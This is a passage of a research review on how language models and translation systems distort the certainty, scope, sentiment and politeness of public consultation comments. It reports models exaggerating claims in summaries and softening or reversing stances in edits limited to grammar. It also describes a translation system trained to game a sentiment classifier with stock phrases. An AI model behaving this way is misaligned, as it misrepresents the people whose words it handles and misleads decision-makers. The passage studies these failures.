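Overall, the odds of containing a broad claim of this kind were twice as high for a summary as for the abstract itself, but the models differed greatly. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a claim. When simply asked to summarize them, ChatGPT-4o made such a claim in 65 summaries, Llama 3.3 70B in 89, and Claude 2 in 19.

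Peters and Chin-Yee report that none of the Claude models they tested differed significantly from the originals in how often they made broad claims. This is weak reassurance about the newest of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made broad claims in 40 of its 100 summaries, twice as many as the abstracts did, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared several models with human experts, using 100 full articles and their summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which publishes short summaries of new medical research. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad claims. For the models' summaries of the same articles, the odds were nearly five times as high as for the experts'. But these experts write for other doctors, who have good reason to care about a study's limits, so a press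 officer or a busy council employee might do worse.

The change of tense should matter less in opinion research than in medicine. Writing "residents oppose the plan" a month after the consultation probably misleads no one. Turning "nine shopkeepers" into "shopkeepers" is more serious, because the reader can no longer tell whether a few of them objected or most did.

Peters and Chin-Yee found more exaggeration in most of the newer models than in the older ones. They collected their last summaries in March 2025, about a year before Belem and colleagues ran their tests. The later tests don't show whether the trend continued, because they measured certainty instead of scope. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, appears in both studies. It had the strongest tendency to broaden claims in the earlier study, but in the later one it lowered the certainty of single scientific sentences as often as it raised it.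 An organiser therefore can't infer much about one kind of exaggeration from a model's score for the other, and would need to check both.

### Do instructions or settings help?

When Peters and Chin-Yee added an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies, most models did worse, and the odds of a broad claim almost doubled. DeepSeek made broad claims in 46 of 100 summaries after a simple request and in 87 after the request for accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, improved from 31 to 24. Asking the models to work step by step made no significant difference overall.

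Belem and colleagues had more success when they told the models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three instructions, the average rate of certainty distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in scientific paraphrasing and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewriting. The instruction about certainty also removed most of the models' tendency to shift certainty upward, which the other two instructions had left in place.

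About 40% of the rewrites still changed the author's certainty, but now roughly as many raised it as lowered it. In a large consultation, such errors might partly cancel out in an average. The changed comments would still misrepresent the residents who wrote them, and a comparison between groups would be skewed if most of the increases fell on one group and most of the decreases on another.

The two studies had conflicting results on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always picks the most probable next word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. They recommend zero for important work. Belem and colleagues found 9% to 20% more certainty distortion at zero than at their usual setting of 1, and most of the extra changes made the text more certain.

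Both results may be right, since the studies used different models and tasks. Perhaps the most probable wording for a summary has a narrower scope but also fewer hedges. None of these experiments tested that explanation, so an organiser shouldn't yet assume that a temperature of zero makes a summary more faithful.

### Evidence of softening

Models can also make a writer sound more neutral. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They chose at random who could use a language model, then divided those with access into people who used it little or only for information and people who had it generate much of the text. They used another model to classify each essay as for, against or neutral.

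The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users of the model than among people who had no access to it. But the heavy users had chosen to rely on the model, and people with no strong opinion may have been the most likely to let it write for them. Heavy users said more often that their essay wasn't in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with it as the other writers were with theirs. If residents use a model to draft their comments, some of the softening may happen before the council receives them, and the residents may not object.

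A second test avoids self-selection because it used existing essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the expert's comments to three models and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The models changed far more of the wording than the students did, and they tended to move the essays towards support for self-driving cars.

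In one example, the student argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. A Claude Haiku model, asked to correct only the grammar, made the conclusion more certain by removing "perhaps". It also reversed the student's reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and made the opposition sound temporary by adding that America wasn't ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The researchers picked this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen.

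In general revisions, words with positive associations became 37% to 54% more frequent, but words with negative associations also became 24% to 38% more frequent, so the models did not simply remove criticism. Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits, the revisions had 31% to 56% fewer pronouns than the original drafts. In a public comment, losing the first person can matter as much as losing a strong adjective. If a model changes "I would lose my shop" to "Local businesses could face challenges," the council no longer learns who would be harmed or how badly.

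Abdulhai and colleagues also looked at peer reviews for a major machine-learning conference in 2026. They chose about 9,000 papers that had one review by a person and another that detection software attributed to a language model. The model-written reviews scored the papers one point higher on average. Since both reviews were of the same paper, differences in paper quality can't explain the gap. But a reviewer who leaves the work to a model may also be less critical to begin with, and the software may have misclassified some reviews.

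Training models to be polite may be one cause of softening. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) gave models short scenes in which a speaker is asked for an opinion on a performance, such as a talk or a piano piece. Each scene specified what the speaker really thought of it, on a scale from zero to three hearts, and whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both. The models chose the speaker's answer from eight options, such as "It was bad" or "It wasn't terrible".

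The larger models' choices were often close to those people had made in an earlier experiment. The two differed most clearly when the performance was poor and the speaker wanted only to be informative. In that case people often chose "It was bad", while the models sometimes chose a softer answer.

In a second experiment, people and three models wrote their own replies. The models hedged more than people did, even when giving praise, which might make a sincere compliment sound uncertain. Human evaluators still preferred the models' replies in 66% of comparisons. Tests that ask readers which summary they prefer may therefore favor a tactful summary over a blunter, more accurate one.

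Zhao and Hawkins studied how models from 2024 and earlier phrase their own feedback, which is a different task from reporting someone else's criticism. A model that is tactful in conversation might still quote an angry resident accurately. The study's results make it plausible that models soften criticism in summaries, particularly if the instructions ask for a constructive or diplomatic tone, but they don't show how common this is.

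### What carries over to opinions

All of these experiments used English, and the two largest measured the certainty or scope of factual claims. A rewrite can change certainty without changing stance strength, change stance strength without changing certainty, or move them in opposite directions, as these constructed examples show.

| Original | Rewrite | Expressed certainty | Stance strength |
|---|---|---|---|
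| "I don't think the plan is good." | "The plan is not good." | Higher | Probably unchanged |
| "I will never accept this plan." | "I have some reservations about this plan." | No clear change | Lower |
| "I will never accept this. It would probably halve my trade." | "I have concerns about this. It would halve my trade." | Higher | Lower |

In the first row, which resembles Kamio's pair of sentences about John's plan, a rate of certainty distortion would count an error that hardly affects the writer's position. The same measure could miss the serious error in the second row, because a person can state reservations with as much certainty as a refusal. In the last row, it would probably rate the rewrite as stronger than the original, although a reader would conclude that the shopkeeper is less opposed.

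The experiments also compared each rewrite with one original, while a consultation summary combines comments from many people. Suppose eight residents are sure that closing the street will increase traffic on Mill Lane, and four only suspect it. "Residents expect more traffic on Mill Lane" is about right for the eight but too strong for the four. There is no single value of *c(original)* to subtract, so someone has to decide whether the sentence should reflect the average resident, the majority or the range of views. If the model's instructions don't specify this, readers won't know which of these the summary reflects.

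Some of the findings should apply to opinions more directly. Models replace "may be" with "is" even when they have room to keep it, and nothing in these experiments suggests that they would stop when the text is a comment about parking. But the rates shouldn't be applied to a consultation, since they varied widely between tasks and models even within English. They are an even poorer guide to other languages, for example to what a model will do with the *kamoshiremasen* in a polite Japanese refusal.

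## Comparisons of originals and translations: sentiment, hedges and politeness

The rewriting experiments used only English, but in a multilingual consultation a person or a program also has to translate the comments. Most research on how translation affects opinions measures sentiment, or whether a text sounds positive, negative or neutral. Sentiment can differ from stance. "The street is noisy and dangerous" is negative, but its author may support closing it to cars. Still, a translation that removes the anger from a comment usually also removes some evidence of stance strength.

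### Opinions that fade to neutral

*How Translation Alters Sentiment* (Mohammad, Salameh and Kiritchenko, 2016) compares 1,199 social media posts in Levantine Arabic, a group of dialects from Syria and its neighbours, with their English translations. Human translators had already translated the posts, and the researchers made a second set of translations with their own program. At least ten people labelled the sentiment of each version, Arabic speakers for the originals and English speakers for the translations, and the researchers used the majority label. They did the same with 2,000 tweets from Syria, for which they had only machine translations. The table shows the percentage of posts with each label.

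| Version | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levantine posts, original | 41.50 | 47.92 | 10.58 |
| Levantine posts, human translation | 35.00 | 43.25 | 21.75 |
| Levantine posts, machine translation | 36.17 | 36.50 | 27.34 |
| Syrian tweets, original | 22.40 | 67.50 | 10.10 |
| Syrian tweets, machine translation | 14.25 | 66.15 | 19.60 |

The share of neutral posts doubled in the human translations and was even higher in the machine translations. The machine translations came from an older statistical system, so today's systems probably do better. But the human translations also lost sentiment, which suggests that better software won't solve the whole problem.

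The human translation had the same label as the original for 71.31% of the posts. Mohammad and his co-authors consider this a modest loss, because on average only 73.82% of the Arabic speakers chose the majority label for an original. That comparison probably understates the loss. The majority label of ten people is more stable than one person's label, so a second group of Arabic speakers would probably have matched the first group's majority labels more than 73.82% of the time.

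To find out why the labels changed, the researchers asked a judge fluent in both languages to examine 100 changed posts from each set. The judge could give more than one reason per post. For the human translations, the judge cited cultural differences in 73 cases and bad translation in 41. For the machine translations of the Levantine posts, the judge cited bad translation in 95 cases and the loss of words that expressed the sentiment in 58. The researchers had picked posts whose original sentiment was especially clear, so these figures don't describe all the changes.

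Sentiment was sometimes lost even when the translation was accurate. One writer said, roughly, "honestly... I have no comment", which Arabic speakers took as criticism, much as an English speaker might say "I am speechless". English readers labelled it neutral. In other cases, the human translator left out an idiom. One post contained an expression of disgust that literally wishes for people to "be loved by a Gecko". Without it, the translation was a neutral question about what the writer could do.

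If a report counts only the comments that take a side, fading can also change the balance between the sides. Among the Levantine posts that weren't neutral, the positive share rose from 46% in the originals to 50% in the machine translations. Among the Syrian tweets, it fell from 25% to 18%. The same program made one group look more favourable and the other less, so one adjustment couldn't have corrected both.

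### Why translated texts can be easier to classify

A later study seems to contradict this. In *Machine Translation for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis*, Chew, Weisman and colleagues (2023) translated about 420,000 tweets in 16 languages into English with Google Translate. They classified the sentiment of the originals and the translations with Polyglot, which has lists of positive and negative words for many languages. Polyglot adds a point for each positive word, subtracts one for each negative word and rescales the total. Polyglot's median accuracy rose from 65.17% on the originals to 70.12% on the English translations.

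Both results can be right, because accuracy here measures only whether the program put each tweet on the correct side. A translation can keep an opinion's side but lose most of its strength, as these constructed examples show.

| Meaning of the original | Translation | Positive or negative? | Strength or certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This plan is an outrage, and I will fight it." | "This plan is bad." | Negative in both, so correct | Much weaker |
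| "Perhaps this plan is bad for us." | "This plan is bad for us." | Negative in both, so correct | Surer |
| "This plan is an outrage." | "This plan is surprising." | Negative, then neutral | Lost |

Mohammad and his co-authors often found the third kind of change, in which a text becomes neutral in translation. Chew and colleagues would probably have missed it because they left out tweets labelled neutral, so a tweet that became neutral would have dropped out instead of counting as an error. They excluded neutral tweets because Polyglot finds no charged words in most short texts, and including them would have made the languages hard to compare.

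The rise in accuracy may also be due more to the software than to the translations, since tools for English are often better. In *Machine Translation for Machines*, Tebbifakhr, Bentivogli and colleagues (2019) trained an English classifier on 1.6 million tweets, but had only 772 each for German and Italian. The German classifier scored 74.4 out of 100 on the original German tweets, while the English one scored 83.2 on ordinary machine translations of them, so the gain from the better classifier was larger than any loss from translation.

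The Arabic study offers a similar clue. When people labelled machine translations of the Levantine posts, their labels matched those of the originals 57.21% of the time, compared with 62.08% for an English classifier given the same translations. The classifier labelled only about 1% of the posts neutral. Few of the originals were neutral, so a positive or negative label was often correct even when translation had weakened the sentiment. A classifier can therefore recover the right label from a translation that no longer conveys the feeling to a human reader, which doesn't help a councillor reading the translated comments.

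Tebbifakhr and her co-authors took this to an extreme by training a translation program to raise the classifier's scores. The program produced five candidate translations of each tweet, and the researchers rewarded the one that made the classifier most likely to choose the correct label. The classifier's scores rose to 84.4 for German and 84.5 for Italian, close to the 85.1 it achieved on the English versions that the researchers treated as correct. But the program had learned to replace positive tweets with "It's good!" or "I'm happy" and negative ones with "it is not good!" or "I'm sorry".

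Nobody would use such a program to translate comments for a council, but it shows that accuracy on positive and negative sentiment is almost no indication of whether a translation kept the reasons, conditions or strength of an opinion.

### Measuring how much feeling changed

To measure degree, researchers need a scale. Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Chinese-English Machine Translation of Emotion-Loaded Microblog Texts*, asked two qualified translators to check about 5,500 emotional posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, after Google Translate had put them into English in May 2022. The translators looked for errors that affected the emotion and rated each as minor (a slight change), major (a shift to a neighbouring emotion) or critical (a very different or opposite one). The researchers defined an error rate for each translation:

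*error rate = (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors) ÷ length of the translation*

About half of the translations failed to preserve the emotion, and 41.58% had a major or critical error. In one post, a player boasted that he was too good at an old game to have any rivals, but the English version read "I just have no friends". The translators agreed fairly well on whether an error existed (kappa 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on how serious it was (0.37), so even experts who read both languages would struggle to say exactly how much strength a comment had lost.

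Joyful posts survived translation best. If the same happened in a consultation, praise would come through more reliably than anger, and the group would look happier than it was. But in the Syrian tweets, positive posts lost far more in translation than negative ones, so this isn't a general rule.

The damage also depends on the language and the direction of translation. In *Challenges in Translation of Emotions in Multilingual User-Generated Content* (Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues, 2021), software flagged tweets whose emotion seemed to change in translation, and native speakers then checked samples of them. They confirmed a mistranslated emotion in about 8% of the tweets translated from Spanish into English, compared with about 27% from English into Spanish, 41% from English into Arabic and 61% from English into Romanian. These percentages cover only flagged tweets, but the gaps are wide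 enough to make one language group's translated comments much less reliable than another's.

Slang and dialect accounted for 60% of the errors in translations from Arabic into English, about twice their share for Spanish. Arabic dialects often form a negative by adding a letter or two to a word, and the software sometimes missed it. One writer who asked God not to forgive a person who was proud of a bombing was translated as asking God to forgive him. Residents who write in dialect may therefore be more likely to have their opinions reversed than those who write in formal Arabic.

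Standard scores for translation quality often miss such reversals. Many count the words that the machine's output shares with a human translation, so one wrong word in a long sentence barely lowers the score. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues, 2021) tested three such scores on 400 tweets, 300 of which contained errors in sentiment alone. No score's correlation with human judgments of the sentiment exceeded 0.39. In a different tweet, about a terrorist attack, the translation dropped a "not" and said that God would forgive the bomber. It got 0.92 out of 1 on one of the scores, while a correct version got 0.93.

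Their remedy is to reduce a standard score when the mismatched words differ in sentiment:

*adjusted score = C × (1 − p)*, where *p = |S(human) − S(machine)| ÷ 2*

*C* is the standard score, and each *S* is the average sentiment of the words that don't match, with strongly charged words counting more. The sentiment values come from a dictionary that rates words from −1 to 1. Suppose the correct translation is "I hate this plan", and the dictionary gives "hate" −0.8, "dislike" −0.4 and "love" 0.8 (invented values). If the standard score is 0.9, a machine translation with "dislike" gets 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72, and one with "love" gets 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18.

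This adjustment is an improvement for consultations because it penalises softened opinions as well as reversed ones, and the researchers report that it brought some standard scores significantly closer to human judgment. But it requires a human translation for comparison, which organisers who rely on software usually don't have. It would also miss most changes in hedging. "Perhaps" is neither positive nor negative, so a translation that dropped it would receive almost no penalty. And if both translators rendered the Japanese refusal as "It may be a little difficult", the adjustment would be zero.

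### A narrower range of words for certainty

Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, studied epistemic words, the vocabulary that hedges come from. These words express how a speaker knows something or how sure they are. The first set of texts came from press conferences that Russian presidents held at G8 and G20 summits between 2000 and 2015. The Kremlin had published official English translations, and the researchers made another set with Google Translate.

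They compiled lists of positive, negative and epistemic words from existing dictionaries, then counted how many different words from each list appeared in each version and how often each word appeared. They treated all forms of a word, such as "believe" and "believed", as the same word.

The human translators used a slightly wider range of words than the Russian originals, choosing synonyms to fit each context. Google Translate used fewer different words and repeated them more often. The researchers then repeated the comparison on a much larger collection, three classic Russian novels by Dostoevsky, Lermontov and Pushkin. The human translations again had the wider vocabulary on every list, and the difference from Google Translate was statistically significant for epistemic words.

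Suppose, for example, that three Russian-speaking residents comment on the street closure. One says it will *navernoe* ("probably") hurt the shops, another says *vidimo* ("apparently"), and the third says *pozhaluy* ("I suppose"). If the software translates all three words as "probably", a program that counts hedges would find no change. But the reader could no longer tell that the second resident was going by what she had seen or heard, or that the third was conceding a point more than making a forecast.

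Narrowing makes people sound more alike without necessarily making the group sound more or less sure. This leaves less information for a later step that separates firm views from tentative ones. It is a different problem from the one that Belem and colleagues measured in English rewriting, where models often replaced "may be" with "is".

Comstock and her co-authors also found that translation moved the texts towards ordinary English. The Russian press conferences contained fewer emotional words than Russian media texts usually do, but both English versions contained about as many as is usual for English texts. Translation made these restrained speakers sound more emotional, while it made the Arabic posts more neutral. Both results would make sense if translation tends to bring unusual texts closer to the average, though neither study tested this.

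Translation also distorted changes over time in the press conferences. Emotional and epistemic vocabulary changed between presidential terms. The human translation enlarged these changes, and the machine translation enlarged them further. The researchers say the machine translation's rise in epistemic words in the last term could count as misrepresentation. A city that repeated a consultation every few years might see a similarly exaggerated trend and attribute it to its residents.

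The usual similarity scores did not reveal the narrowing. For Lermontov's novel, the researchers represented the meaning of each version as numbers and measured how close the versions were. The human translation scored closer to the original, but the two translations also scored as very similar to each other, and the scores did not identify epistemic words as a difference.

This evidence has several weaknesses. Word lists can't distinguish a "believe" that expresses doubt from one that introduces a firm opinion. The press conferences amount to only about ten thousand words of Russian, and the novels are nineteenth-century fiction. A literary translator may vary a word just to avoid repeating it, so more variety isn't always more accurate. The machine translations came from the Google Translate website, not from a language model such as Claude, and a model that takes the whole document into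 account might choose synonyms more like a person. Researchers could make the same comparison wherever official translations exist, as they do for many European Parliament debates.

### What English does with honorifics

*JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, notes that Japanese builds respect into its verb forms and that English has no grammatical equivalent. A translator has to add words to convey the respect, and those words have their own meanings.

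Suppose a resident writes to the council *Kono keikaku ni wa hantai itashimasu*. The sentence means "I oppose this plan", and *itashimasu* is a humble form of "do" that a person might use when writing to officials. The table shows three constructed translations.

| English version | What the translator does with the honorific | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|
| "I oppose this plan." | Drops it | A plain objection, perhaps a little blunt |
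| "I respectfully oppose this plan." | Replaces it with an adverb | A formal objection |
| "Thank you for all your work on this plan, but I'm afraid I can't support it." | Turns it into thanks and regret | A friendly objection from someone who appreciates the council |

The first version keeps the resident's stance. The third may be the most pleasant to read, but it is the least reliable because it replaces her respect with warmth and adds appreciation that she never expressed. Only the word "can't" still shows her opposition. A sentiment program would find "thank" and "support" in this version, and a summarizer might report that residents valued the council's work.

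Japanese sentences can also omit the subject, and *JP-TL-Bench* notes that translation systems often supply the wrong one in English. The short comment *Hantai shite imasu* can mean "I am opposed" or "They are opposed", depending on what came before it. If a resident is reporting her neighbours' view and the software writes "I", the translation attributes their opposition to her.

### Adapting politeness to the reader

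Language models can adjust politeness well when asked, at least in translations into Japanese. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had American employees of a large technology company write five invented emails to a supervisor: a request, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a thank-you. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 translated each email using three different prompts. The first only asked for a translation. The second described the sender and the Japanese recipient and asked for a polite tone. The third also explained Japanese business etiquette.

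With the plain prompt, the model still addressed the supervisor by first name and only added a polite ending such as *-san*. With the second prompt it switched to family names, and with the third it added job titles. The number of words that intensified an apology or thanks rose from 6 in the English emails to 7 with the plain prompt and 12 with each of the other two prompts. The directness of the requests and refusals barely changed.

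Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated all 15 translations for politeness, directness and formality, and rated how willing they would be to comply with the email. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Prompt | Appropriateness | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| With the recipient described | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| With etiquette explained | 5.83 | 5.64 |

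Both longer prompts produced significantly more appropriate emails than the plain one, but the difference between the two longer prompts could be due to chance. Only the prompt with the etiquette rules clearly improved willingness to comply compared with the plain one. The gains are small, partly because the plain translations already scored well.

The raters never saw the English, so they could judge only whether an email suited a Japanese office, not whether it still meant the same thing. A translation can therefore get a better rating for tone while being less faithful to what the writer said. The meaning changed in at least one email. The American who asked for more time had explained that a colleague's dashboard was out of date. With the third prompt, the model added a phrase that means "my failure to check properly". This is conventional modesty in Japanese, but a reader who took it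 literally would think that the sender had admitted a mistake.

Consultations that report in English often need translation in the opposite direction, which is harder in one respect because the translator has to work out how much of the courtesy hides a message. The American's email said what he wanted, so a translator into Japanese could add courtesy without guessing at his purpose. Tenzer and colleagues give the example of a Japanese employee who is asked whether a report will be ready by five o'clock and replies "It is possible" to signal hesitation. A literal translation sounds like a yes. They didn't test whether a model would detect the hesitation. Instructing the model to adapt the reply for English readers might help, but it could also misrepresent people who mean exactly what they write, like the traffic engineer.

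Tests between other languages confirm that politeness is harder to translate than content. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) compared ten translation systems on 5,624 short scenes from film and television subtitles, in every direction between Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. For each scene, a language model wrote a checklist of about 16 yes-or-no questions. They covered whether the translation kept the facts, tone and purpose, and whether its honorifics and level of formality suited the speakers' relationship. A translation's score was the share of questions to which the judging model answered yes.

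All ten systems did best on facts, worse on tone and purpose, and worst on formality and social fit. In one scene, a speaker gently tells someone in Indonesian that they can't change the past. Google Translate's Korean version was accurate and ranked in the top quarter on a standard quality score, but it met only 2 of its 23 criteria because it sounded cold.

The standard scores were also low for many good translations. Among the translations by Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Google's most capable models, between 62.0% and 69.6% of those in the bottom quarter of a standard score still met at least 90% of their criteria. Many of these were probably free translations that adapted the wording to the situation, as a good interpreter does. An organiser who used such a score to choose a translation system might reject one for translating this way.

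Context and instructions helped here as well. On a set of difficult scenes, seven models met an average of 36.4% of the criteria when they received only the text. Adding a description of the scene raised this to 40.3%, also telling the models to analyse the purpose and tone of the message raised it to 49.0%, and adding notes on the two cultures raised it to 51.3%. The notes helped much less than the instruction, which suggests that the models already knew many of the conventions but didn't apply them unprompted.

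Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the checklists, judged the results and was one of the ten systems tested, so its own ranking may be biased. Such bias is less likely to have caused the decline in scores from facts to formality, because that decline appeared in every system.

Language models can use too few honorifics or too many. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) compares honorifics in Wikipedia and in the output of language models. GPT-4o used honorifics in 56.1% of cases when it translated into Hindi, compared with 86.6% in Hindi Wikipedia. But when models wrote new text in Bengali, most used more honorifics than Bengali Wikipedia. An organiser who translates a summary back for residents could therefore sound disrespectful to one group and overly formal to another.

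### Translating more than once

That second translation is common in multilingual projects. A Turkish comment may be translated into English for analysis, and the English summary may then be translated back into Turkish for the residents to check. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) repeated such round trips in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They had two small language models translate English news articles, book passages and film scripts (150 of each) into another language and back, up to 100 times. After each round, they measured how many of the original facts remained.

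In the news articles, both models lost facts four to five times as fast on average through Thai as through French. German and Dutch did about as well as French or slightly worse, while Vietnamese and Chinese fell between French and Thai. The researchers suggest that similarity to English and the amount of training text in each language explain the pattern. Mixing two models in one chain didn't reliably help or hurt. The mixture did worse than either model alone through French, but fell between the two through Thai.

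One article reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his lorry and wrote off a passing car. After the article had been translated into Thai and back 100 times, it said that a small car had received compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. The early rounds are more relevant to consultations, which would never translate a comment 100 times. By the second round, the facts were still roughly right, but the slabs had only caused "damage" to the car. A change of that size would turn a resident's warning that the plan would destroy her business into a complaint about costs.

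The models were far smaller than the best ones available in 2026, and the researchers measured facts and wording, not stance or hedging. They found that stricter instructions and a lower temperature reduced the loss. Lowering the temperature may not work as well for opinions, because Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion at temperature zero when models rewrote English text.

A single round trip through English can change what tweets say, even when they mostly stay positive or negative. When Chew and colleagues translated their tweets into English and back, Polyglot's median sentiment accuracy fell only from 65.17% to 64.76%. But in 6 of the 16 languages, the average tweet ended up further in meaning from its original than the original was from the most similar other tweet in the collection.

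Translating a comment into English and back can also hide what the English version lost. If a program drops the polite *desu* when it translates a Japanese comment into English, it may add *desu* again on the way back because that is the usual style for a letter to officials. The refusal, "It may be a little difficult", goes back into Japanese almost word for word, so the resident who checks it recognises her polite no. The English reader, who has seen only the English version, still thinks she is worried about the details.

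## Comprehension tests: can models recognize indirect disagreement?

Before translation, a model could label the stance of each comment in its original language, then attach that label to the translated text. This would help only if the model recognised that "It may be a little difficult" can be a refusal. Researchers have tested related abilities in several languages, but mostly with requests, insults and everyday conversation rather than opinions on a proposal.

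### How the tests work

Most of these tests consist of an utterance, its context, a set of candidate meanings, and a human baseline, which is the score people get on the same questions.

For example, a question might ask whether a resident who writes the constructed comment "My mother can only walk a few steps" is giving information, objecting, thanking the council or offering help. In one version, she writes it on a form that asks who lives in her household, and the right answer is "giving information". In the other, she writes it in response to the plan to close the shopping street, and the right answer is "objecting". A model has to use the context to get both right, because always choosing the literal meaning, or always choosing a hidden one, gets only one of them right.

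Guessing among four options scores 25% on average. The options also make the task easier than real analysis, because a summarizer has to consider that a remark might be an objection without seeing that option listed.

The correct answers in these tests depend on human judgment, and people disagree. Winkler, Blaschke and Plank (2026), in *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian*, collected 438 questions and indirect answers from subtitles, such as "You hungry?" and "Just black coffee for me", which counts as a no. Sorting such answers is close to stance detection, which means deciding whether a text is for or against something. Two experts who labelled 100 of the English pairs agreed only moderately when choosing among six labels (kappa 0.53). Agreement was higher (0.70) on pairs that were simply yes or no.

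Native readers of different languages may also judge the same message differently. In *PragAlign* (Zhong and Hachisuka, 2026), nine Chinese speakers and three Japanese speakers ranked three possible replies in each of ten situations, each group in its own language. The two groups preferred the same kind of reply in five situations. They tended to agree about facts and commitments but differed about brevity, boundaries and how much to explain. Three Japanese readers are too few to generalize from, and both groups judged how appropriate a reply was, not what it meant. Still, the result is a reason to have native speakers write each language's answer key.

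### Two tests in Korean

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote 120 pairs of questions like the one about the mother for *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*. In one version of a pair, a husband says "It's nice outside" when his wife asks about the weather. In the other, a wife says it to a husband who keeps lying on the sofa, to suggest that they go out. The indirect versions conveyed requests or suggestions, promises, and feelings such as praise, but there was no category for refusals.

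The researchers gave the questions to 12 models and to 52 young Korean adults. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the human participants and seven of the models.

| | Direct speech | Indirect speech |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 75.22 | 80.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.17 | 74.72 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.72 | 58.06 |
| Mistral Large | 83.61 | 55.56 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 81.39 | 47.22 |
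| Mistral Medium | 87.50 | 45.83 |
| Solar 10.7B | 84.44 | 45.56 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.94 | 25.83 |

Every model except Claude 3 Opus did worse on indirect speech, by an average of 32 percentage points. Most wrong answers came from taking a hint literally instead of recognizing what it implied.

All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the models a council could use now would do. But the table shows that models with similar overall accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo scored 71% overall and Claude 3 Opus scored 72%. GPT-4 Turbo got 42% of the indirect questions wrong and 15% of the direct ones. Claude 3 Opus got 25% of the indirect questions wrong and 31% of the direct ones, which suggests that it often read a hidden purpose into a plain remark.

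The answer key may also contain mistakes. In one question, a restaurant employee tells waiting customers "It's sold out", and the keyed answer is that this is a suggestion to eat elsewhere. All 12 models chose "providing information" instead, but so did all 52 native readers, which suggests that the question is at fault.

*Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, August 2026) tested newer models, with pictures as context. Each question combines a picture of a scene, an indirect request made in it, and four possible purposes for the request. Gemini 3 answered 93% of the English questions and 88% of the Korean ones correctly, and GPT-5.2 answered 82% and 78%. These gaps between languages are small given that there were only 45 English and 57 Korean questions. The questions also differed between the languages, so the Korean set may have been harder.

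English and Korean differed more clearly in the kinds of mistakes models made. In English, models rarely erred by missing a cultural convention, but in Korean they often kept to the literal meaning when the speaker wanted something done. Kim and colleagues trace the Korean errors to gaps in the models' understanding of Korean food culture, group norms, generational differences, and words that imitate sounds or movements. This finding is qualitative and doesn't include an error rate.

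The researchers also sorted the requests by how indirect they were. The table shows the average accuracy of all the models, including several small ones.

| Degree of indirectness | Example | English (%) | Korean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional request | "Can you open the window?" | 80 | 77 |
| Strong hint | "I wish we had some fresh air." | 85 | 58 |
| Mild hint | "The air feels stuffy." | 45 | 50 |

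Accuracy in Korean fell as soon as speakers began to hint, while in English it fell only with the mildest hints. Even GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 together missed 30% of the mild hints in English and 25% in Korean. The resident's comment about her mother's walking is this kind of hint, because it doesn't refer to the plan.

### Missing knowledge and missing context

A model can misread a comment because it hasn't learned a convention, or because the comment lacks cues any reader would need. A better model or a note about the convention may solve the first problem, but the second requires more information about the comment, even with a stronger model.

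Persian *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness, is a good test of knowledge. For example, a guest first declines tea that she intends to accept. Software that took her "no, thank you" literally would mistake it for a refusal, which is the opposite of the mistake in the Japanese example.

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) had five models play a role in 450 scenes. Another model judged whether each reply followed Persian custom. When custom called for *taarof* and the scene was in English, the models replied appropriately 34% to 42% of the time. Native Persian speakers did so 81.8% of the time, and people with no Iranian background 42.3%. A human reviewer who doesn't know the convention may therefore be no better a safeguard than these models.

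The researchers then translated the scenes into Persian and retested the models. DeepSeek V3 improved from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o gained 33 points. The situations were the same, so these models must have known much more about *taarof* than they applied in English. This is a reason to label stance before translating. However, the models are old, and the researchers mostly tested how the models replied rather than how well they understood other people's replies.

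Language doesn't always make such a difference. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 66% on both the Chinese and English versions of MultiPragEval, a test of implied meaning.

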